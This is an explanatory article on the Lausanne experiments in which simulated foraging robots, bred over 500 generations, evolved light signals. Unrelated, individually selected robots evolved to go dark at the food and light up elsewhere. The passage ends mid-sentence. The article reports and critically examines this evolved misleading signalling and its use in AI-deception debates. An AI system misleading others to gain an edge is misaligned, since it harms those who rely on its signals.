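# Foraging robots that evolved to hide or misdirect food signals: the Lausanne experiments and their use in debates on AI deception

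## Cues, signals and kinship: what the experiments set out to test

Between 2007 and 2011, Dario Floreano, a roboticist at the Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, and Laurent Keller, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Lausanne, published a series of experiments on the evolution of communication. Their co-authors included Sara Mitri, who began the work as their doctoral student. The team bred simulated robots over 500 generations. The robots foraged in small colonies in an arena that held a food source and a poison source. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see, but the researchers did not program the light to mean anything.

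How the robots evolved to use their lights depended on how the experimenters bred them. Colonies of clones, and colonies that the experimenters kept or discarded as a whole, evolved light signals that helped their members find food. Unrelated robots that competed individually evolved to emit less light near food, and their colonies did worse than colonies without working lights. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, called this strategy deceptive, and journalists and writers on AI have repeated the word. The concealment came from selection among individuals, though some retellings attribute it to rivalry between colonies.

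The experimenters were after an older problem in evolutionary biology: why would an animal give others useful information when doing so costs it something?

### Cues and signals

A mouse crossing a forest floor rustles the leaves, and an owl can find it by the sound. The rustling is a cue, which is information an animal gives off as a by-product of what it does. Rustling did not evolve because of its effect on owls.

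A honeybee's waggle dance is a signal that conveys the distance and direction of a food source, and other bees fly out accordingly. In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) defines a signal as something that changes the behaviour of others, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response has also evolved.

The third condition makes the origin of signals hard to explain. An animal gains nothing by signalling if no other animal responds, and animals cannot evolve a response to a signal that does not exist. The usual explanation, which Mitri takes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, is that signals begin as cues. An injured bird moves awkwardly, for example, and predators that attack awkward birds eat more often. At that stage the awkwardness is a cue. Once predators reliably respond to it, a healthy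 parent can draw a predator away from its chicks by flapping about as if hurt. Selection can then favour the flapping for that effect, which makes it a signal.

Selection can also reduce a cue that helps rivals or predators, because animals that give off less of it do better. An animal's body limits how much it can reduce a cue. A mouse, for example, cannot walk silently, but it can step differently or avoid dry leaves. Mitri mentions ravens that seem to keep their roost-mates from learning where they have found food.

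### Why tell anyone about food?

A forager that finds a patch of food with room for only some of its group can eat if it keeps quiet. Calling may take no effort, but it brings the others, who may push the forager off the patch. In *Why Information Can Be Free*, Čače and Bryson (2007) describe passing on knowledge as giving up a competitive advantage. In the robot arena, only eight of a colony's ten robots could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other away from the food.

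In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that deceivers should invade a population of honest signallers whose receivers act on the signals. A mutant that sends false signals benefits from the receivers' trust, leaves more offspring than its honest neighbours, and passes the trait on. Dishonest communication should therefore be much more common in nature than biologists had supposed. Field studies have since found many cases. Great tits give false alarm calls that scare other birds off a crowded food source, and ravens lead others to search empty caches.

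Yet much animal communication is informative. Since 1978, researchers have struggled to explain why it stays that way, and Mitri reviews three possible reasons.

One of three things that can keep signals honest is the burden of producing them. Under Amotz Zahavi's "handicap principle" of 1975, a display of quality stays honest if it burdens a weak animal more than a strong one, because the weak animal cannot bear the burden of faking it. The principle suits courtship, threats, and displays by which prey discourage a predator from a hopeless chase. It suits food calls less well, since a weak bird can announce food as easily as a strong one. By design, the robots in the 2007 experiments bore no such burden when they emitted blue light, so the experimenters could look at the other two, kinship and selection between groups.

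### Hamilton's rule and the level of selection

W. D. Hamilton worked out the argument from kinship in 1964. An animal passes on its genes by having offspring, but copies of the same genes sit in its relatives, and they spread when the relatives have offspring. Biologists use the term kin selection for the process by which a trait spreads because of its good effects on relatives. Hamilton's rule gives the condition for a costly helpful act to spread:

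*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the reproductive success the actor loses through the act, *b* is the reproductive success the recipients gain from it, and *r* is the relatedness between actor and recipients. In ordinary animals *r* is about one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. It is 1 for clones and 0 for strangers.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a caller loses 2 units by signalling food and its group-mates gain 10 units in total. A gene that causes calling then loses 2 units through the caller and gains 10*r* through the group-mates who also carry it, so the gain exceeds the loss when *r* is greater than 0.2. Calling spreads among full siblings (*r* = 0.5), where the gene gains 5 units, but dies out among cousins (*r* = 0.125), where it gains 1.25, even though each call would bring the group a net gain of 8 units.

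Animals that stay near their birthplace live among relatives, which raises *r*, but they also compete with those relatives for the same food and space. If my sister's extra meal comes out of my brother's share, the benefit to kin shrinks. Theoretical work that Mitri cites found that the two effects can cancel out. Kinship alone is therefore less reliable support than the formula suggests, and it matters whom the relatives compete against.

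Selection between groups changes that. If one animal makes the same call in a group of ten unrelated animals that would otherwise have 20 units each, it ends with 18 and the other nine average a little over 21. If only the highest-scoring individuals breed, the caller loses out even to members of silent groups. But if whole groups breed or fail together, calling can spread even when *r* is zero, because the caller's group has 208 units and a silent group has 200. Biologists had already shown that changing the level of selection changes how much bacteria cooperate. According to Mitri, nobody had tried this with communication.

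Biologists disagree about how much of social evolution kinship explains. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature*, and 137 theorists signed a rebuttal. Birch and Okasha (2015) attribute much of the dispute to loose use of key terms. The dispute matters less for the robot experiments than for field studies, because the experimenters could set both the relatedness within a colony and the level of selection, then observe what evolved.

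### Breeding robots instead of animals

The direct way to test these ideas would be to breed a social species for many generations under different conditions. As Floreano and colleagues point out, highly social animals have long generations and are hard to breed in the laboratory. Bacteria breed fast enough, but it is difficult to vary how much signalling reduces their fitness or to measure the result. Mathematical models are easy to vary, but they usually leave out noise, differences between individuals and physical crowding.

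Artificial evolution gets around this. Each robot or simulated creature has a genome, a string of numbers that determines how it behaves, usually by setting the connection strengths in a small neural network. The first generation gets random genomes and behaves more or less at random. The experimenter scores each individual on a task, selects high scorers as parents, combines parts of two parents' genomes (crossover), makes a few random changes (mutation), and tests the offspring on the same task. After hundreds of rounds, the behaviour can be quite effective without anyone having designed it. Mutation keeps producing worse variants, and selection removes them only as fast as they lose points, so the method does not simply compute the best strategy.

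Mitri also argues for using robots, or simulations faithful to a real robot, because most models treat signalling as separate from everything else an animal does. A robot with a body and a camera gives off information just by being somewhere, so the experiment includes cues even if the experimenter did not plan for them. She states that the robots were not meant to represent any particular species. They communicate by light because that was the signal their hardware could produce.

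### What earlier simulations had left open

Researchers had been evolving signals in simulated creatures since the early 1990s. In the first studies, sender and receiver both benefited when communication succeeded. Bruce MacLennan and Gordon Burghardt rewarded both whenever information got across, and communication evolved. Noble and Cliff (1996) repeated their experiment in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, with broadly similar results. Because the sender was rewarded too, these experiments did not raise the question of why an animal would signal when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

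In *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*, Ackley and Littman (1994) gave speakers no reward for communicating. Their creatures, which saw poorly but heard well, lived in groups of eight on a large grid, where they had to find food and avoid predators. Since they mostly bred within earshot, a speaker was usually "talking to family", and truthful signals evolved. So did creatures that exploited them. Tal (1998), who summarised the paper for a seminar at Tel Aviv University, reports that creatures that did not communicate scored −12 at best, while the best communicators scored 142. Early communicators, which scored 26, nearly died out when some of the −12 creatures evolved a way to mislead them. Communication did best when newcomers joined a group only as offspring of matings between nearby groups, not as randomly chosen migrants. Tal also notes that the study ran each version only once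 or twice, which is weak evidence of what generally evolves.

Oliphant (1996), in *The Dilemma of Saussurean Communication*, isolated the problem more clearly in four simulations. A shared code evolved when selection acted on both sending and receiving, but not when it acted on receiving alone. The code also evolved when the same partners met repeatedly and could respond to each other's past behaviour, and when the population was spread out in space. Oliphant attributed the spatial result to kin selection.

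In 1999, however, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that spatial layout has effects of its own and that neither study had shown relatedness to be the cause. Reggia and colleagues (2001), in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling*, also found that breeding among neighbours favoured signals. Their food signals arose most readily when food was hard to find and came in large amounts, conditions in which the finder presumably loses least by sharing.

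Mirolli and Parisi (2005), in *How Can We Explain the Emergence of a Language*, varied kinship directly. A creature stands at one end of an 11-cell corridor with a mushroom at the other, and can tell whether the mushroom is edible only from the cell next to it. It gains 30 points for each edible mushroom, and loses 5 for each poisonous one and 1 for each step. Another creature beside the mushroom sends a signal and earns nothing for it. A hearer that always knows which of the 420 mushrooms are edible scores 4,200, the maximum. Half the mushrooms are poisonous, so a hearer that ignores the signals wastes nine steps walking towards each of those 210 and scores 2,310, or 55% of the maximum.

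When speakers were drawn at random, the population cycled between useful and worthless signals. Useful signals first appeared as a side effect, because a network that sorts mushrooms internally tends to emit different outputs for the two kinds. Hearers began to rely on these signals, and scores rose. Speakers that benefited from others' signals but gave misleading ones themselves then spread until the signals were worthless and hearers ignored them again. Averaged over ten runs, the population scored about 65% of the maximum, not much better than with no communication. The cycle is close to what Dawkins and Krebs had described, with the addition that receivers stop listening. When Mirolli and Parisi raised the probability that the speaker was the hearer's full sibling, both the signals and the scores improved.

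However, a 10% chance of hearing a sibling worked almost as well as always hearing one. Mirolli and Parisi explain that their population had become genetically similar, so even speakers who weren't siblings often shared the hearer's genes. It is therefore uncertain whether speakers at the "unrelated" end of their scale were unrelated to the hearers.

Mitri also criticises the 2005 study for reporting no statistical analysis, which makes its results suggestive at most. She further objects that both it and Ackley and Littman's study claim to be about altruism, although their speakers lost nothing by signalling. Emitting light did not itself disadvantage the Lausanne robots either, but a robot that drew others to the food could lose its place there. When a hearer did well in the mushroom world, the speaker lost only relative standing.

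Earlier work had tested the effect of relatedness on communication only in a preliminary way, and had not tested the effect of the level of selection. Floreano and colleagues varied both. They formed colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and bred the next generation from either the best individual robots or the best colonies. Unrelated robots selected individually were the only group of the four in which neither kinship nor colony-level selection favored helping others.

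## The robots, the arena and the selection procedure

All four treatments used the same robots, arena and foraging task. They differed only in how the experimenters put colonies together and chose the parents of the next generation. The robots were simulated copies of the s-bot, a real machine 12 cm across that drives on two tracks. A ring around its body can light up blue, and its 360-degree camera detects red and blue light.

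### The arena and the score

The arena is a square, 3 m on a side. The food and the poison stand near opposite corners, each 100 cm from its corner. If that distance runs along the diagonal, they are about 224 cm apart. Each source has a 10 cm radius and constantly emits the same red light, which a robot's camera can detect from anywhere in the arena. The only difference is the circle of paper on the floor beneath each source, which is grey for the food and black for the poison. Each circle has a 25 cm radius and covers about 2% of the floor. Infrared sensors on the robot's underside detect the paper's shade, but only once the robot has driven onto it.

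Each trial starts with the ten robots of a colony at random positions and lasts one minute, or 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds. At each step the robot's controller reads the camera and the floor sensors and sets the tracks and the light for the next step. A robot gains one point for every step on the grey paper and loses one for every step on the black paper. A robot that reaches the food after 20 seconds and stays there scores 800. If it first spends 5 seconds on the poison and reaches the food after 30 seconds, it scores 600 − 100 = 500.

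Each colony went through ten trials, which reduced the effect of chance in the starting positions. A robot's performance was its total score over the ten trials, and a colony's performance was the average across its robots.

The published scores are on two scales. Floreano and colleagues (2007) report a mean performance of 259.6, while Mitri's thesis gives 0.43 for the same colonies because she divides by the number of steps in a trial. A trial has 1,200 steps, but the first figure is only about 600 times the second, and neither Mitri nor the 2007 team explains the factor of two. Anyone who rebuilds the experiment should therefore compare the treatments and not expect to match the raw scores.

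### Why sharing costs something when light is free

Emitting blue light did not in itself lower a robot's score, except in some later experiments that added a penalty for it. But revealing the location of food could lower the score, because other robots crowded around the food.

Robots benefit from information about the food because one that drives towards any red light may well end up at the poison, and robots already feeding partly hide the food's red glow from the rest. A blue light at the food would help the others find it sooner. But there is room for only eight of the ten robots at the food, and a feeding robot that others push off the paper for ten seconds loses 200 points.

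The dimensions are consistent with a limit of eight robots at the food. If the food source is a solid object that robots bump into, eight robots, each 12 cm across, can stand in a ring around it. The centres of any robots behind them would be just over 25 cm from the middle of the food, beyond the edge of the paper. Even a colony that found the food instantly could average no more than 960 points per trial, because two of its robots would always be left out.

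Floreano and colleagues therefore treat lighting up at the food as an act that lowers the signaler's own fitness, the kind to which Hamilton's rule applies. The experimenters did not set the size of this loss, which changes during a trial. A robot that feeds alone and attracts one companion loses little, since there is room for both, but the loss grows as the places around the food fill up.

### The controller

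The controller is a simple neural network with ten inputs connected directly to three outputs. One input registers the food paper and another the poison paper. The other eight come from the camera and give the average amounts of red and blue in each 90-degree quarter of the robot's surroundings, scaled to between 0 and 1.

Each input connects to each output through a weight, a number between −1 and 1, so 30 weights determine everything the robot does. To compute an output, the controller multiplies each input *x* by its weight *w*, adds up the products and applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1:

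output = tanh(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀)

Two of the outputs drive the tracks. The sign of each determines whether its track runs forwards or backwards, and the size determines the speed. The third output turns the light on when it is greater than zero. Since tanh never changes the sign of a number, the light is on exactly when the weighted sum is positive.

A worked example with invented weights makes this concrete. Suppose the light output has a weight of 0.5 on the food input, 0.4 on red light ahead and −0.2 on blue light ahead, and that all the other inputs are zero. On the open floor the food input is 0. If the camera picks up 0.5 of red and 0.3 of blue ahead, the sum is

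0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14

and the light is on. On the food paper the food input is 1. With 0.8 of red and 0.4 of blue ahead, the sum is

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.74

and the light stays on. Now change only the weight on the food input, from 0.5 to −0.5. At the food the sum becomes

−0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.26

and the light goes off. On the open floor nothing changes, because the food input there is 0 whatever its weight, so the sum is still 0.14 and the light is still on. A single weight can therefore make the difference between a robot that marks the food and one that lights up on the open floor but goes dark when it feeds.

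The food and poison inputs also give the robot a short memory. Each is set to 1 when the floor sensors detect its paper and is multiplied by 0.95 at every step after the robot leaves, so it falls to half in about 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds. If the second robot in the example slid off the food paper and its camera inputs stayed the same, its light would stay off for 14 steps and come on again at the fifteenth. After three seconds the input is below 5% of its original value, so a robot cannot use this memory to find its way back across the arena.

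### The genome

In a robot's genome, eight bits encode each weight, which allows 256 values between −1 and 1, and 30 weights take up 240 bits.

To make a new genome, the experimenters drew two parents at random from the selected robots. With a probability of 0.05, they cut both parents' genomes at a random point and swapped the pieces. They kept one of the two resulting genomes, chosen at random. Then each bit flipped with a probability of 0.01. Most offspring were therefore copies of a single parent with a few flipped bits, 2.4 on average, and about 9% had none.

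If the eight bits work as an ordinary binary number, flipping the first one changes the weight by about 1, which is enough to turn the food weight in the example from 0.5 into −0.5. Flipping the last one changes it by less than 0.01.

Mitri describes a slightly different robot in her thesis, although the chapter is based on the 2007 paper and reports the same results:

| | Floreano and colleagues | Mitri |
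|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 11 |
| Weights | 30 | 33 |
| Genome length | 240 bits | 264 bits |
| Probability of crossover | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The eleventh input is a "bias", which always has the value −1. Without it, a robot whose other inputs were all zero would stand still with its light off, because every weighted sum would be zero. The bias allows a default behaviour, such as driving forwards with the light on. A robot would seldom have no other input, since the red sources are visible across the whole arena, but the bias also shifts the point at which the other inputs switch the light on or off.

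The two descriptions cannot both be right for the same runs, and the thesis version is probably correct. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) gives 33 genes and cites the 2007 paper for them. The 11 inputs, the 264 bits and the crossover probability of 0.2 all reappear in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), although that study used smaller colonies. The difference is unlikely to alter the main findings, but someone trying to reproduce the numbers would have to choose between the two versions.

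### Four ways to breed a colony

Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. After the trials, the experimenters selected 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents in one of two ways. Under individual-level selection, they chose the 200 robots with the highest scores, regardless of colony. Under colony-level selection, they ranked the colonies by average performance and chose every robot in the best 20, whatever its individual score.

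The researchers formed the new colonies in one of two ways. For colonies of clones (*r* = 1), they made 100 new genomes and copied each one to all ten robots in a colony. For unrelated colonies (*r* = 0), they made 1,000 new genomes and assigned the robots to colonies at random. Two robots in an unrelated colony could still share a parent, since 200 parents produced 1,000 offspring, but they were no more likely to do so than two robots from different colonies.

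The two choices combine to give four treatments. Among unrelated robots under individual-level selection, a feeding robot that attracts others may lose its place at the food, and with it its chance of ranking in the top 200. Only nine of its 999 competitors are colony-mates that can gain from its light, so their gains hurt its chances much less than its own lost points do.

Under individual-level selection, a robot in a group of clones may lose its place to another robot with the same genome. The ten clones can score differently because they start in different places and get in each other's way, so some can reach the top 200 while others miss it. If the light helps enough of them reach the top 200, the genome that produced it spreads.

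When whole colonies breed together, losing a place at the food to a colony-mate does not lower a robot's chance of reproducing, because the colony has just as many robots feeding as before. But selection works less precisely on colonies of unrelated robots than on colonies of clones. The parents from 20 colonies of clones carry at most 20 different genomes, all of which have produced a good colony, while those from 20 colonies of unrelated robots can carry 200, including the genomes of robots that contributed little or nothing.

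Floreano and colleagues ran each treatment for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times, each time from new random genomes. Evolution can take different courses from different starting points, so researchers can use the repetitions, or replicates, to tell typical outcomes from those that occurred only once or twice.

### Colonies without lights

For each treatment, the team also evolved 20 control populations in which the blue lights did not work. These robots could still see red light and evolve to forage, but they could not give each other information by blue light. The team could then tell whether working lights had helped or harmed a population by comparing its final performance with that of its control.

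The four ways of breeding differ in how well they produce good foragers even when no robot can signal, so each treatment needed its own control to isolate the effect of communication. Floreano and colleagues averaged the performance of all 100 colonies over the last 50 generations, which gave one number for each replicate. They compared 20 such numbers for each condition with statistical tests that do not assume a normal distribution. Using one number per replicate is cautious, because the colonies within a population share ancestors and are not independent observations.

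The control measures the effect of having lights throughout evolution, not the effect of switching them off in a colony that evolved with them. It also cannot distinguish a signal from a cue, because robots that emit light at random still make the food area brighter once several have gathered there. The team tested that possibility separately in its 2009 work.

### Measuring signals and responses

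Performance alone does not reveal how a colony uses its lights, so Floreano and colleagues defined two further measures. The signalling strategy, *s*, compares how often a robot emits light in the two places that matter:

*s* = (share of steps at the food with the light on) − (share of steps at the poison with the light on)

A robot counts as being at the food or the poison when it is on the paper. A colony's *s* is the average over its ten robots and lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when light is more common at the food and negative when light is more common at the poison. A colony whose robots have their lights on for 90% of their time at the food and 30% of their time at the poison has *s* = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

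Because *s* is a difference, it does not measure the total amount of light, so robots that are always lit and robots that are never lit both have *s* = 0. It also excludes light on the open floor. A robot that is dark on both papers and lit everywhere else has *s* = 0, even though its light misleads any robot that associates blue with food. For the unrelated robots under individual-level selection, *s* should therefore be read alongside data on where else they lit up.

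The response to light, *b*, comes from a small test outside the foraging task. The experimenters placed a robot 50 cm from a stationary robot that was emitting blue light, and after ten steps checked whether it had moved closer or further away. They tested each of the ten robots four times and calculated

*b* = (number of approaches − number of retreats) / 40

If 28 of the 40 tests end with an approach and 12 with a retreat, *b* = 0.4. A value of 1 means that every robot approached in every test, and −1 means that every robot moved away in every test.

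Mitri describes a stricter version, in which the lit robot is 35 cm away along each of two axes, again about 50 cm in a straight line. A test counts as an approach only if both distances shrink, and as a retreat only if both grow. Other outcomes count as neither but are still included in the total number of tests, which tends to pull *b* towards zero. Both versions last only half a second and use a single light, so they measure a robot's immediate reaction, not its behaviour over a whole trial among nine moving colony-mates.

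Whether the light helps other robots depends on both measures. If *s* and *b* are both positive, robots light up at the food and approach light, so the light leads others to the food. If both are negative, robots light up at the poison and avoid light, so the light keeps others away from the poison. If the signs differ, the light drives others away from the food or draws them to the poison.

### Simulation and physical robots

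All of the evolution took place in a simulator. With real robots, testing one generation of one population would have taken 1,000 minutes (100 colonies × 10 trials × 1 minute). At that rate, running 500 generations nonstop in a single arena would have taken 347 days for one population and about 152 years for all 160, including the controls.

The simulator reproduced the physics of the s-bot, including its movement and collisions with other robots. Mitri recognises that such a simulation is only as good as its match with the real robot, and recommends comparing the two systematically.

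At the end of the experiments, Floreano and colleagues loaded an evolved genome into physical s-bots. They state that these robots "displayed the same behavior observed in simulation" and provide a film. A photograph in the paper shows s-bots lit up in blue around the food. This was a real test of the controller, because a physical camera or slipping tracks could have made it fail.

The demonstration on physical robots is a weak test of the experiment's conclusions. The team does not state how many trials it ran or which treatment the genome came from, and it gives no physical scores to compare with the simulated ones. Mitri cites the project as an example of systematic comparison, but the passage she refers to repeats the paper's claim without measurements. The most important gap is that showing evolved robots forage and light up as expected does not establish that the simulator got the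 strength of crowding effects right. How much a robot loses by sharing food depends on how robots collide and push each other near it. The team also did not evolve any robots in hardware, so the comparisons between the four treatments rest entirely on simulated colonies.

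## The 2007 results: useful signals in three treatments, harmful ones in the fourth

Robots in all four treatments evolved to forage. Even in the control colonies, whose blue lights did not work, more than half of the robots found the food within 30 seconds and then stayed near it. The control colonies' scores already differed between treatments.

Clones under colony-level selection did best. The two treatments with individual-level selection came in the middle, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.39). Unrelated robots under colony-level selection did worst. Floreano and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all the other comparisons.

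They attribute the ranking to how efficiently each way of breeding picks out good genomes. Their evidence, unpublished in 2007, appeared in Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, which compared the same four ways of breeding in different simulated robots. These were 2 cm wide and earned points by pushing tokens to one side of a half-metre arena. In the simplest task, a robot could move a token by itself and kept the point for it. Unrelated robots bred as whole teams again did worst, because poor foragers in good teams also bred.

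That explains which treatment came last in 2007 better than it explains which came first. In the token task, unrelated robots under individual-level selection did best, probably because each generation included 1,000 different genomes instead of 100. When Waibel and colleagues equalized the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome, the advantage disappeared. Clones did equally well in that task whether the experimenters selected individuals or teams, whereas in the 2007 arena they did better under colony-level selection.

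The difference may come from the selection rule. In 2007 only the top 20% bred. Waibel and colleagues point out that, under such a cut-off, selecting individuals may favour genomes whose luckiest copy scores very high but whose average is lower. This could happen if one clone reached the food early while its copies waited outside the ring. But when they tried a 30% cut-off in their own tasks, the two groups of clones still tied, so the 2007 lead of the colony-selected clones remains partly unexplained.

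### The effect of working lights

Over the last 50 generations, colonies with working lights outscored their own controls in three treatments and fell short of them in the fourth. A chart in Mitri's thesis gives gains of 14.1%, 16.7% and 7.1% and a loss of 4.7%, each with p < 0.01. The loss belongs to unrelated robots under individual-level selection. The gains appear to belong to the other three treatments in the order shown here:

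| Colony and level of selection | Rank without lights | Change with lights | Where robots lit up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, colony-level | highest | +14.1% | at the food in 12 replicates, at the poison in 8 |
| Clones, individual-level | middle | +16.7% | at the food, or weakly at the poison |
| Unrelated, colony-level | lowest | +7.1% | at the food, or weakly at the poison |
| Unrelated, individual-level | middle | −4.7% | away from the food |

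Floreano and colleagues write in their summary that communication evolves readily when colonies consist of similar individuals and when selection acts on colonies. Either condition was enough on its own. Clones evolved useful signals when they were selected individually, and unrelated robots evolved them when they were selected as colonies. The second result agrees with the argument from group selection.

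Unrelated robots under colony-level selection seem to have gained least from their lights. Selection was least efficient in this treatment, so the lights may have been less useful to these colonies, or the robots may have been slower to evolve good ways of using them. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

### Light at the food or light at the poison

Clones under colony-level selection evolved two different signalling systems. In 12 of the 20 replicates, the robots lit up mainly near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those they moved away from blue light.

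The more the robots in a replicate lit up at the food, the more they tended to approach light. Floreano and colleagues found a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 means that both measures put the replicates in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The 12–8 split is no evidence that evolution favours the food system, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

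Lines that signalled food scored 259.6 on average (standard deviation 29.5), 32% more than the 197.0 (standard deviation 16.8) of lines that signalled poison. The team suggests this is because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and because others can see its blue light even when feeding robots block the red glow of the food. A robot that marks the poison, by contrast, loses a point for every step it stays there, so selection favours leaving, which leaves the poison unmarked.

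Floreano and colleagues do not compare the poison-signalling lines with colonies that had no lights, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 20 lines together averaged

(12 × 259.6 + 8 × 197.0) / 20 = 234.6

If working lights raised the average by 14.1%, the control colonies averaged 234.6 / 1.141 = 205.6. The food-signalling lines would then be about 26% above the control and the poison-signalling lines about 4% below it. The poison lines are also below the control if the correct gain is 16.7% or 7.1%. This does not show that poison signalling did harm, because the two sets of figures may not cover the same generations and 4% is well within the variation between lines. But the figures suggest that marking the poison gave these colonies little or no advantage over having no lights, and that the whole gain came from the food-signalling lines.

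### Why colonies kept the worse system

The eight lines with the poison system kept it throughout the last 200 generations, even though it was much worse, and no other line switched to it.

Floreano and colleagues explain that a signal and the response to it have to change together. Suppose a colony of clones lights up at the poison and avoids blue light. If a mutation makes its robots light up at the food instead, they still avoid blue light, so the first robots to feed drive the others away. If a mutation changes only the response, the robots approach blue light, which leads them to the poison. Either mutation lowers the colony's score, and a colony with a low score does not reproduce. To reach the better system, a genome would have to acquire both changes at once, or keep one of them through generations in which it was a handicap.

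The biologist Sewall Wright described this kind of situation in 1932 as a landscape in which height represents fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, so a population on a low peak stays there even if there is a higher one across the valley. For the robots, the two systems are the peaks, and colonies whose signals and responses do not match are in the valley.

The team inferred the valley from the lack of switches and from this reasoning. It did not test the valley directly by building mismatched colonies and scoring them. The other two treatments with useful signals provide some indirect support. Robots in those treatments evolved the same two systems, with correlations between signal and response of 0.81 for clones under individual-level selection and 0.60 for unrelated robots under colony-level selection. Lines that signalled at the food again scored higher than lines that signalled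 at the poison.

But the poison signals were much weaker in two of the treatments. Poison-signalling clones under colony-level selection had their lights on for 82.3% of the time they spent on the poison paper, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual-level selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony-level selection. In those two treatments, three lines of clones and one line of unrelated robots did switch from signalling at the poison to signalling at the food during the last 200 generations.

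One would expect this if weak signals make the valley shallow. When robots on the poison are dark four-fifths of the time, their colony-mates learn little from blue light, so they lose little when a mutation disrupts the system. But there were only four switches, and the treatments also differ in how precisely selection works, so signal strength may not be the only cause. Floreano and colleagues do not explain why the poison signals were weaker in these two treatments.

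They do conclude more generally that a communication system can last even if it is arbitrary and inefficient, because the first workable system to become established makes it harder for better ones to evolve. They compare this with honeybee dance dialects. The Lausanne group later studied the role of such historical accidents in its own right.

### Unrelated robots under individual-level selection

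In the fourth treatment, colonies with working lights performed 4.7% worse than their controls. This loss is small next to the gains in the other treatments, but it needs explaining, because the robots could have matched the controls by evolving to keep their lights off or to ignore blue light.

In all 20 replicates, the robots tended to emit blue light when far from the food. In 17 of them, the robots also tended to approach blue light, although one would expect them to avoid or ignore it because it usually appeared where there was no food. If approach and avoidance were equally likely, at least 17 of 20 replicates would show approach about once in 780 experiments.

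Selecting the highest scorers for 500 generations can leave a colony worse off, because a robot becomes a parent by scoring more than other robots, and it can do so in ways that lower the average score. Waibel and colleagues showed this with unrelated robots under individual-level selection. Their arena held small tokens, which one robot could push, and large ones, which needed two. For 300 generations, the two robots that brought in a large token received five points each, and the teams collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The experimenters then gave one point to every member of the team for each large token, which kept the token's total value at ten points. Robots that kept to small tokens now outscored their team-mates. By generation 500, the teams were collecting a smaller share of the large tokens than of the small ones, and their overall performance had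 fallen significantly.

Like a robot that pushes a large token, a robot that lights up at the food gives something up for a benefit that mostly goes to its competitors. That explains why useful signals did not last in the fourth treatment, but not why colonies with lights did worse than colonies without them. If the robots had simply given each other no information by blue light, the two kinds of colony should have done equally well, so the lights must have done some harm.

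Floreano and colleagues offer "a potential explanation". Early in evolution, robots lit up at random. As they became better at foraging, they gathered around the food, so more blue light came from there than from elsewhere, and robots that approached blue light found food sooner. Selection therefore favoured attraction to blue light, even though no robot was signalling. Once robots followed blue light, a robot that lit up far from the food could draw competitors away from it. The team calls this a deceptive strategy that reduces competition at the food, a label that could be wrong even if the sequence of events is right.

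One of the two pieces of evidence Floreano and colleagues give for the sequence is an additional experiment in which they forced the robots to light up at random, and the robots evolved to approach blue light. This supports the first stage, since it shows that crowding at the food is enough to make light worth following. But they mention the experiment in a single sentence and give no figures for it. It also doesn't show whether the same thing happened in the colonies that controlled their own lights. That would require evidence that attraction rose before robots began to light up mainly away from the food, and the 2007 paper tracks only performance from generation to generation.

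The second piece of evidence is that attraction to blue light fell significantly during the last 200 generations (p < 0.05). This should happen if robots were slowly evolving to ignore a misleading light, but also if the light had merely become uninformative, because robots would then gain nothing by following it.

The 2007 data are consistent with two strategies, both of which lead robots to emit light mainly far from the food. One is suppression, in which a robot switches its light off while feeding, and its light on the open floor is left over from the first generation. Changing a single weight in the controller can be enough to produce this pattern. The other is false signalling, in which robots evolved to light up on the open floor because this led others the wrong way.

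Telling the two apart would require knowing whether robots lit up on the open floor more often than their random ancestors did. The signalling score leaves out the open floor, so it cannot show this. The team mapped where robots lit up across the arena for one food-signalling and one poison-signalling colony, both from the clones under colony-level selection. It published no such map for the fourth treatment.

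The team also did not show how the colonies lost their points. The brief test of attraction did not measure how often robots in a real trial followed a light to the wrong place, or how much feeding time they missed. The explanation also requires that robots that lit up away from the food scored better than those that did not, since otherwise selection would not have spread the habit. The 2007 paper does not compare the two groups' scores. Two years later, Mitri and colleagues tested the explanation by tracking light emission, attraction and selection pressure through all 500 generations.

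## The 2009 experiments: how light near the food was suppressed

Floreano and colleagues' 2007 explanation requires attraction to blue light to evolve before feeding robots stop emitting it. Mitri and colleagues tested this in the same treatment, with unrelated robots under individual-level selection, in two experiments, each with 20 replicates of 500 generations.

In the random-light experiment, each robot's light came on with a probability of 0.5 at every time step, regardless of the robot's position or genome. In the evolved-light experiment, the genome determined when the light came on, as in 2007. Driving and the response to blue light could evolve in both experiments, so any difference between them comes from the evolution of light emission.

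### Random light as a cue

To measure how strongly randomly lit robots mark the food once they gather there, the team compared the concentration of light in different parts of the arena. They divided the time that robots spent lit in each area by the area's share of the floor, which is 0.024 for the food paper, 0.024 for the poison paper and 0.953 for everything else. They then expressed each result as a fraction of the total. As an invented example, suppose robots spend 30% of their time at the food, 2% at the poison and 68% elsewhere, and are lit half the time everywhere. The halves cancel, and the concentration at the food is

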